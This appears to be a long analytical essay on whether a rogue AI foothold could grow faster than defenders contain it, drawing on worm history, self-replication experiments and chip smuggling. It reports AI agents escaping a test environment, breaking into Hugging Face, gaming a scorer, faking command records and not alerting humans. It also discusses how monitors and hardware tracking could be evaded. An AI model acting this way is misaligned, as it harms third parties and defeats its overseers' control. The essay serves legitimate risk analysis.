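Patching slows the worm as well as reducing the number of machines it can infect. If owners fix half of the vulnerable machines, a random search hits an unfixed one half as often, so $K$ halves too. When Code Red became active again on 1 August, $K$ was about 0.7, and Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the systems in the meantime. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red* (2002), found a smaller share by testing ten thousand of the previously infected addresses every day. Despite heavy news coverage, only 32% of the machines had the patch before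 the worm returned, and the figure then rose to 64%.

An earlier version of Code Red had spread much more slowly because a programming mistake made every copy search the same lists of addresses. New copies found few machines that older ones had missed, so the number of infected machines grew only linearly and stayed small. Exponential growth began on 19 July, when a corrected version gave each copy its own addresses to search.

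### Doubling times and human response

The corrected version of Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, spreading to about 2,000 a minute at its peak. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives Code Red's doubling time as about 37 minutes, longer than the 23 minutes that a $K$ of 1.8 implies. About six and a half hours after the outbreak began, a campus network began filtering out the worm's traffic because of congestion. By then, Code Red had had time for at least ten doublings on either estimate.

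Slammer attacked Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. Many sites were blocking its traffic within an hour. That was quick by human standards and eased the load on networks, but Slammer had reached almost every vulnerable machine before the first sites acted.

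A larger response would hardly have helped. By the formula for the latest time a response can start and still succeed, one ten times as large could start only 3.3 doubling times later, which is about two hours for Code Red and 28 seconds for Slammer. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such fast worms have to be automatic.

Owners could have stopped both worms by patching their computers in time. Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw Code Red exploited 23 days before the main outbreak, and a patch for the one Slammer exploited months before that worm appeared.

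### Why the captured machines brought so little power

Slammer's captured machines only searched for more machines with the same flaw. They could not earn money, find a different flaw or write a better worm, so Slammer could not keep growing once its targets ran out. It also had diminishing returns to scale, because within about three minutes its copies were filling so much of the network with search traffic that each new copy added little. Code Red existed only in a machine's working memory, so a reboot removed it, but an unpatched machine could be reinfected.

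A worm that stops growing can still be hard to eliminate. Moore and colleagues warned that a more sophisticated version of Slammer might have stopped searching for new targets after ten minutes and lain dormant on more than 75,000 machines. Investigators might never have identified many of those machines.

Conficker, which appeared in 2008, was more dangerous because its author could send it new instructions. Infected machines checked a changing list of internet domain names for them. By early February 2009, defenders were registering as many of the names as they could before the author did and pointing the names to their own servers, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009). The Conficker Working Group's *Lessons Learned* (2010) says the group's biggest success was keeping the author from controlling the infected machines, and credits the cooperation of the national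 registries and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system.

The blocking did not stop every update. Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* reports that a variant released in February 2009 updated nearly a million machines that carried an older version. According to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*, the worm then began to use peer-to-peer connections, which let infected machines pass updates to one another without a domain name that defenders could block.

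Cleaning the machines went much worse. More than five million were still infected in January 2011, according to *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (Chapman, 2011). The working group's chairman, Rodney Joffe, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group* that "the operation was a complete success, but the patient died." Six years after defenders took over the command channel, *Post-mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) still found nearly a million infected machines, although the attackers had abandoned them.

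Blocking a domain name cuts off every machine that looks there, so the work doesn't increase as the worm spreads. Cleaning has to reach each machine separately, and the owner may not know or care that it is infected. In the median country that Asghari and colleagues studied, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year, or halved about every eighteen months. This was proportional containment, but a foothold that doubled every month would have grown about eighteen times as fast as this cleanup could shrink it. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers saw the disarmed machines as too small a threat to bother cleaning. Yet some of these machines also belonged to another criminal network, GameOver Zeus.

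### A worm that works out its own attacks

Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to examine each machine, guess at its weaknesses and try something else if the first attempt fails. The model is freely downloadable and fits on a single high-end processor, so no AI company could cut off the worm's access to it. In each of 15 trials, the researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, each with at least one planted weakness, and let it run for seven days without human help.

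On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. Fewer than half of the attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but when one copy failed, others tried the same machine and often found another way in.

The worm took about five days to reach half of the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. At first it grew linearly, by about three machines a day. In the growth equation applied earlier to fraud, linear growth corresponds to a $b$ of 0, so a foothold ten times as large grows at a tenth of the percentage rate. However, 33 machines are too few to establish returns to scale, since five doublings from a single machine would almost fill the network.

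The worm could exploit more than one kind of weakness. Three machines had flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. With access to published information about these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It also exploited careless settings and weak passwords, which software patches don't fix. Defenders therefore cannot stop such a worm by fixing one flaw, and they may have only days to fix a newly announced one.

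The evidence that the worm could run on stolen computing power is weaker. In the main runs, the model ran on processors that the researchers provided, so the worm never depended on captured hardware. In a separate test, the worm got the model running on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having suitable processors. The others could help the worm spread but had to send their queries to a machine that could run the model, so the supply of suitable processors would limit a larger outbreak.

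The experiment shows that software can break in, adapt and copy itself without a person directing it. The worm's speed and reach are a poor guide to how it would spread on a real network, because every machine in the experiment had a weakness and could reach every other, and nobody was defending them. The researchers had also supplied purpose-built tools for copying, which an escaped system might have to write for itself. But they deliberately did not try to hide the worm, and it left regular traces that monitoring software could detect. A malicious designer would try to remove those traces.

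### Copying a whole model

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a fuller test of whether an agent can copy the model itself. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent had to break into a server, install a complete AI model there and get it to answer queries. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

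| Agent | Model it had to copy | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 33% |

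The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they copied a freely downloadable model instead. Qwen3.6-27B, the smallest agent in the table, also completed a chain, in which each new copy attacked the next machine. After one initial instruction, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes.

Such chains are still fragile. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had only one try, a three-step chain would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. A real worm could try again, but it would face harder targets. Palisade's servers each had one simple weakness and no defences, and the agent knew where to find the servers. A real worm would have to search for reachable, vulnerable servers with the right processors, which, according to the paper,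 is likely to be the main bottleneck.

The UK AI Security Institute has recorded a similar rise in capability, with success on its replication tests going from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to the Palisade paper. However, the institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. Its tests cover separate steps, so the 60% is not the chance of a complete escape.

### The warning of an internet takeover

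In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months. Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026) reports that he cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and said that a network of AI agents spread by malware could cause billions of dollars in damage. Damage on that scale would not require a takeover. Guan and colleagues note that NotPetya, an ordinary worm, caused more than $10 billion in damage in 2017.

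Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that OpenAI's agents had done exactly what their training rewarded, in a test environment with very lax security. His objection is a reason to doubt that agents will start an outbreak for their own purposes. It is a weaker reason to doubt the danger of an outbreak, because a criminal could deliberately release an AI-driven worm.

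John Thickstun of Cornell University thinks a takeover is unlikely anytime soon. He would find the fear more realistic if there were evidence that these models could replicate on other systems, and he argues that the most capable ones need huge data centres that hardly anyone could host. The experiments by Guan's team and by Palisade provide such evidence for small models. They do not refute his point about the largest ones, because even Claude Opus 4.6, which was the best at copying, copied a model small enough to run on two processors.

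An outbreak's spread depends mainly on whether new copies keep finding new targets. Suppose a million suitable servers were open to attack. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes for each copy, and a population that doubled every hour would infect them all in less than a day. A worm that kept adding three machines a day, as Guan's did at first, would need more than 800 years. Nobody has published a test against a defended network that would show which growth rate is more realistic.

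Detection would probably come too late to stop the faster of these two worms. The median company takes ten days to notice an intruder, according to a 2024 figure quoted in the Palisade paper. Schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch their software, Gulf News reports, so many of their machines would be vulnerable to a worm. But few of those machines are likely to have processors that can run a capable model.

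## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent left a message where others could find it, and within five days about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had started separately were communicating and often working together. The group grew without the agents copying themselves the way a worm does, which shows that a foothold can grow by recruiting systems that are already running on someone else's computers.

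Most of the public evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own technical account. The other, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment and agreed on the questions with OpenAI, but OpenAI set the dates METR could investigate and could redact confidential details. The investigators had six days on site. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

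### What the agents were after

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. It also switched off the filters that stop its public models from doing dangerous hacking. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

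Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task noticed that the others were downloading software through the same internal server, and that it could leave messages there. In its first message, the agent asked for ideas.

Three hours later, 53 agents had posted messages, and after six hours the number was 76. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The number of participants doubled about every half hour at first, but only about every 29 hours over the last few days. Only agents that OpenAI had started could join the message board, and many of the later recruits came from new batches that the company launched on 10 and 11 July.

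Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They avoided relying on this because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, so by METR's account the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the calculated flags. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack, this was the main motive for about 60%. Another 30% or so mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

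### Recruitment and cooperation

About 700 agents joined the attack. Early on 11 July, one of them found a way to read private data from Hugging Face's servers. The share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. No majority discussed so far has mobilised such a large fraction of its resources so quickly.

One agent with a large computing budget issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents that had little of their budget left and pressed them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. Some agreed, reasoning that the result would help the others. This is some evidence for the worry on Christiano's list that copies of one AI system may cooperate more easily than human groups. But their cooperation was far from perfect. Agents overwrote one another's work,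 and after one accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

### From the first attempt to containment

The first known attempt to get past the network controls came during training, two months before the attack. The day count in the table starts from that attempt.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tries to reach the internet through the software server and fails | 0 |
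| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | 4 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server | 18 |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the server | 49 |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the test, which they allow to continue | 50 |
| 5 July | Staff take the server offline after an outage | 58 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server | 61 |
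| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 64 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out | 66 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 69 |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the test | 72 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and starts wider containment | 73 |

The detection lag depends on what counts as the start. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers 73 days after their first attempt and 55 days after their first successful use of the internet. If rebuilding the server ended one outbreak and a second began on 8 July, the second lasted 12 days. Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they broke in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI.

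OpenAI lost much of this time after its staff had seen warning signs. One internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI took the server offline eight days later, after the agents' heavy use had crashed it. By contrast, staff began stopping the test within six hours of the alert on 19 July.

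Neither company knew at first who was responsible. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, it had not determined which model was behind it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

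The agents had also been using a stranger's account with another company to store stolen credentials and attack tools. OpenAI identified that account only after the alert of 19 July, about ten days after the agents began using it. Hugging Face had also found the account in its own investigation. Each company held part of the evidence, and they linked the two cases only after comparing what they had.

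Even with these lags, the majority could contain some footholds. If a foothold of 0.01% doubles every month, the majority can wait 55 days and still contain it by mobilising a thousandth of its resources. If the foothold doubles every half month, the same majority can wait only about 43 days (1.4 months in the earlier table of deadlines). Waiting even 43 days would be too long if the foothold could keep growing as fast as the message board did in its first three hours.

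### Why the foothold did not last

The agents gained access and information but no lasting resources. Neither investigation reports that they copied their own weights to outside machines, earned money or rented computers. They used each stolen credential to obtain more, and in under 13 hours they went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access in several groups of machines. But they could not turn that access into a larger computing budget, so their access grew in jumps that depended on OpenAI continuing to run them.

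The attack faded mainly because a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once, at about 01:30 on 12 July, rather than because of Hugging Face's response. The agents that stopped included all eleven that METR ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. METR does not know why they stopped, but suspects that some outside process ended them. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day, so the episode is weak evidence that a two-day response would stop such a group at full strength.

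A foothold can survive a purge even if none of its members do, as long as later agents find their tools or have learned their habits. OpenAI erased the agents' first message board when it rebuilt the server, but the research model had been trained while that board existed, and its agents built a new one. On 19 July, agents running a different model found stolen key material and code that earlier agents had left on the server. They used these to regain administrator rights and then read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

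The cleanup was slow even though OpenAI owned the computers. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July staff had reported that every known use of the research model's family was shut down, but they found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

### Whether the agents were "rogue"

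Some security experts, including the SentinelOne researcher quoted earlier, blame the people who ran the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lessons, such as isolating any machine that runs untrusted code, are old, and that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new.

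There is also good evidence that training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. The tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used for OpenAI's public products. This supports the view that the test was badly set up. But a hundredfold cut would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and one agent's message had been enough to start the board.

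Negligence does not fully explain the attack, because after OpenAI fixed the first flaws, the agents found others in the same server that nobody had known about. The transcripts also show that the agents understood the attack was not part of their task, contrary to Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that they might not have considered it cheating. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

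CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The two explanations are compatible, since careless training can produce a misaligned system that then escapes through careless security. For containment, it matters little whether an agent breaks into a company out of malice or because training rewarded similar behaviour.

The agents pursued aims that nobody had intended, but they were not fully rogue, because OpenAI could stop them once it decided to. They come closer to what METR calls a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. That term fits only loosely, because OpenAI started the agents deliberately, though it had not permitted what they did together.

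### METR's earlier warning

METR had examined the risk of rogue deployments before the attack. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. In one part of the study, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining he was an evil version of its model Claude and looking for ways to start a rogue deployment without getting caught, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. The Decoder reports that METR also documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies.

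METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust, so one would probably not have survived an active investigation. METR expected robustness to increase substantially in the following months as models improved.

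The July attack fits the first two findings. The agents' foothold survived a server rebuild and an alert that staff did not act on, but most of it was gone within about a day once OpenAI set out to remove it. The attack is weaker evidence on whether robustness had increased, because the agents were mostly trying to deceive an automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. A system that expected investigators and prepared for them would be a harder test.

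OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing. It estimates that the monitor in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, about nine days earlier than the alert of 19 July. OpenAI now also expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This change may matter more than the extended monitoring, since OpenAI had a correct alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

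The estimate assumes that agents keep writing down what they intend to do. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while something else happened. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed changed the logs its monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors use a different record. The fakes METR found were small and obvious tests. The agents did not appear to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. A model that had learned that people read its reasoning might write less down, and OpenAI could then lose its extra nine days.

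## Smuggled chips and secret weapons plants as tests of concealment

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on computers that OpenAI owned and paid for. To grow much larger, a rogue system would need its own hardware. A common argument, the *conspicuousness argument*, holds that the majority would notice such a build-up before it mattered, because nobody can gather hardware on a large scale in secret. Processors draw electricity and give off heat. Somebody also has to buy, house and maintain them, and each step leaves records or involves people who may talk.

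A version of this argument supports Plan A, a proposal from the group behind *AI 2027* for the United States and China to monitor AI chips together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that most chips sit in enormous data centres and that sales records can be used to trace most of the others. The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a world total of about 20 million H100 equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia processor from 2022. The missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 of these. The 0.01% foothold in the earlier examples would be only about 2,000, so the governments could find nearly all the world's chips and still miss it.

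### Four secret nuclear projects

Governments have tried to hide much larger things than 2,000 processors. In the table, centrifuges are the machines that enrich uranium.

| Project | Size | Time hidden | Who found out, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, United States | about 130,000 workers at its peak | three years from the public | Soviet intelligence, through spies inside the project |
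| Natanz, Iran | underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges | about two years | Iranian exiles, apparently through informants |
| Fordow, Iran | tunnels for about 3,000 centrifuges | about three years | Western intelligence, by methods still largely secret |
| Al Kibar, Syria | one reactor | about six years | Israeli and US intelligence, from photographs taken at the site |

The Manhattan Project is the hardest case for the argument that large secret projects are too conspicuous to hide. It built whole towns, yet Germany never learned how far it had got. The Soviet Union had spies, and the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov also inferred in 1942 that the West was working on an atomic bomb, because Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. But the project had the help of a government that could censor newspapers and guard its sites, and a rogue AI would not have that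 help.

Syria's Al Kibar reactor shows that a careful builder can hide most signs of a project from satellites. In a *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the officials said they had known since about 2001 that North Korean nuclear specialists were dealing with senior Syrians, but did not learn which region to search until 2005. Satellite images then showed a large building whose exterior was already complete. The Syrians had put it in a canyon, added thin walls and a false roof to disguise its shape, and piped in cooling water through an underground tank. No power lines led out of it. Dozens of photographs, some taken inside, finally showed that it was a reactor in the spring of 2007. Even after Israel bombed the site, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency doubted that it had been a reactor, according to the Nuclear Threat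 Initiative.

In at least three of the four cases, the decisive evidence seems to have come from insiders rather than from electricity use or construction. A rogue AI could run servers with few human helpers, so fewer people could betray it. Its copies might not betray it either, since none of the agents in the Hugging Face attack alerted a human.

Even after a secret project is discovered, stopping it can take months or years. Israel's intelligence chief told the White House about Syria's Al Kibar reactor in April 2007, according to Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*, and Israel destroyed it on 6 September. US officials judged that Syria could have begun operating the reactor at any time in the previous month, though it probably needed more testing. The public learned of Iran's plants at Natanz in 2002 and Fordow in 2009, but the United States did not bomb either until June 2025.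 Exposure still led to inspections, sanctions and sabotage that limited what Iran could do in the meantime. But even if an aligned majority acted in five months, as Israel did, a rogue AI foothold that doubled every month would grow 32-fold between discovery and action.

### Chips smuggled to China

Processors are much easier to move than reactors. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s there by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone.

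Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, made its estimate in two ways. It added up the public allegations, which came to almost 300,000 H100s, and adjusted the total for false claims and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each was likely to sell. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, which are reassuringly close, although both methods used some of the same cases. But Epoch had to assume what fraction of smuggling is detected, the figure that matters most for the conspicuousness argument. It used a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

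Two alleged schemes account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list of diversion cases. Either most smuggling happens through large schemes, or large schemes are easier to catch, and there is some evidence for the second. One broker's $120 million order was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia, while reporters found dozens of small sellers whose total trade nobody had counted.

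Trade data can also reveal smuggling before anyone identifies the smugglers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found likely smuggling routes in Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. The aligned majority could infer from such discrepancies that chips are missing, but would still have to locate the machines.

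Prosecutions come even later. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers, 29 months after the scheme allegedly began. One of them, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment alleges that he helped set up dummy servers for a US inspector after the real ones had gone to China. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that surveillance cameras recorded the conspirators using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. At least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. At Epoch's conversion rate, that is about 29,000 H100s, or more than 14 times the example foothold.

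On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, a Californian whom prosecutors accuse of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, mostly in 2023 and 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that the indictment relies on bank records and emails. A packing list showed 27 servers going to Kuala Lumpur, but a co-conspirator allegedly told a Malaysian official by email that all of them had gone on to China. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that prosecutors in Taiwan had indicted nine people over another shipment a month before Lui's arrest.

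The smugglers left the traces that the conspicuousness argument predicts, but investigators mostly used them to reconstruct what had happened, when the processors were presumably already running in China. Smugglers have an advantage that a rogue AI might lack, because selling restricted chips is legal inside China. Few governments would knowingly let a rogue AI keep its servers, so its hardware would be safe only while nobody knew whose it was.

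### Many small thefts

A rogue system could avoid needing a large site by taking a little computing power from each of many owners. Criminals already do this to mine cryptocurrency. By early 2018, Smominru, a network of hijacked computers, had spread to more than half a million Windows machines and mined coins worth about $3 million, or about $6 a machine. That is roughly the price of an hour's rental of two processors that can run a capable AI model.

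Ordinary machines would be even less useful to an AI system, because most have no chip powerful enough to run a language model (Import AI, 2025). Cloud accounts are better targets. In 2021 Charles Parks, a Nebraska man, used invented company names to get more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two cloud providers without paying, and mined nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. He kept this up for about eight months while putting off questions about his unusual use and unpaid bills. At the rental prices given earlier, $3.5 million would pay for running 75 to 120 copies of the larger model for eight months.

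Scattered machines suit agents that commit fraud or look for security flaws, because each agent can work alone and slow connections between sites hardly matter. Training a large new model normally requires many processors with very fast links, though researchers are learning to spread training over smaller clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that this trend makes hidden clusters harder to find by inspection, but suggests that whistleblowers and checks on who holds each chip could still work. Neither would help much against hijacked processors, because they stay where they are recorded as being and their owners don't know there is anything to report.

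Somebody would probably find part of a scattered foothold. If it had 100 equal sites, each with a 1% chance of discovery in a given month, the chance of at least one discovery that month would be 63%. But each discovery would remove only 1% of the foothold, and a foothold that doubled monthly would replace that loss in about half a day. Discoveries would contain a scattered foothold only if one site led investigators to many others, as a caught smuggler's records can expose earlier shipments.

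### How small a hidden data centre could be

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how large an unregistered data centre must be for governments to find it reliably. The threshold is about 10,000 H100s, which draw around 10 megawatts, if the owner makes no effort to hide the site. A site that size fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but usually needs cooling towers, which are rare on such small buildings. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and hotels.

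The evidence for the 10,000 limit is thin. It comes from one program that classified satellite images, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies might do better. They also consider only specialised AI chips, so their analysis doesn't cover a cluster of gaming cards.

The table combines their findings with the example foothold, which begins with 2,000 H100s and doubles every month.

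| Size in H100s | Share of world total | Months to reach | How visible a single site would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0005% | already larger | fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive features |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | already larger | hard to tell from an ordinary commercial building |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 2.3 | mostly detectable unless disguised |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 5.6 | difficult to hide, but nobody can rule it out |
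| 1 million | 5% | 9.0 | about as many chips as records leave unaccounted for |

A majority that mobilises 1% of its resources has to start removing this foothold within 7.2 months. If it spots the site at 10,000 H100s, it has almost five months left, about as long as Israel took to act on Al Kibar. If the site stays disguised until it reaches 100,000, the majority has about six weeks left.

Those figures assume that the rogue AI puts all its processors in one building, which it has little reason to do. The 4,300 to 6,800 processors that business email fraud might pay for would be too few to stand out even then. In practice, they would sit in other companies' data centres, which observers already know about. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may leave observers "in the dark about who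 uses it". Construction exposes a rogue AI that builds its own site for 10,000 or more processors. One that rents is exposed mainly through its contracts and payments, and one that hijacks machines is exposed through whatever their owners notice.

### What hiding costs

Hiding a large site can be very expensive. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines putting 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Satellites would probably miss the site once it was running, but only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and governments can track them. Large training runs also need constant repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had an interruption about every three hours. The study concludes that only a rich state could manage such an underwater project, and that an ordinary industrial building would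 be a much easier disguise.

Disguising the work itself also takes computing power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in small-scale tests that hiding the rhythm of training from a power meter required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

By Epoch's figures, smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that Nvidia says it does not repair them. If a rogue AI spends everything its processors earn on buying more, paying double halves its growth rate. A foothold that would have doubled every month then doubles every two months, and the majority has 16.3 months to respond instead of 7.2. Hiding at that price is worthwhile only if it delays the response by more than nine months. The Super Micro case, with 29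 months between the alleged start and the charges, suggests that it could. If the majority doubled every year and concealment cost so much that the foothold grew more slowly, the foothold's share would shrink even if nobody looked for it.

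## Invasive species and the critical size of an AI population

In most of the examples so far, a foothold could grow however small it was. In nature, a newly arrived species often dies out while its numbers are low, and some populations grow only above a critical size. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, argue that populations of cooperating AI agents can have a critical size too. If so, a majority could contain some footholds just by keeping them small, but tests on a few agents would reveal little about what a thousand could do.

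### Whether a newcomer can grow at all

While a newcomer is rare, its growth rate depends on conditions the resident type has created, because a few newcomers barely affect their surroundings or one another. For a rogue foothold, those conditions include the majority's banks, identity checks and security teams.

In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price gave a name to a way of behaving that no rare newcomer can displace. Let $E(A,B)$ be the payoff to an individual that follows strategy $A$ when it meets one that follows $B$. A resident strategy $R$ is an *evolutionarily stable strategy* if, for every alternative $M$, either

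$$E(R,R) > E(M,R)$$

or those two payoffs are equal and $E(R,M) > E(M,M)$. The first condition usually decides the matter, because a rare newcomer meets almost nobody but residents. If newcomers do exactly as well against residents as residents do, the few meetings that involve newcomers on both sides break the tie.

If the majority's way of running the world were stable in this sense, any tiny foothold's share would shrink. But the definition covers only the alternatives that exist so far, so a new hacking method could end the stability. It also doesn't cover a newcomer that arrives in large numbers.

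Even a newcomer with an advantage usually dies out by chance. In 1927 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane considered a single carrier of a new gene who leaves $1+s$ offspring on average, while everyone else leaves one. If the number of offspring varies at random (following a Poisson distribution), the chance $\pi$ that the line survives for good satisfies

$$1-\pi = e^{-(1+s)\pi}$$

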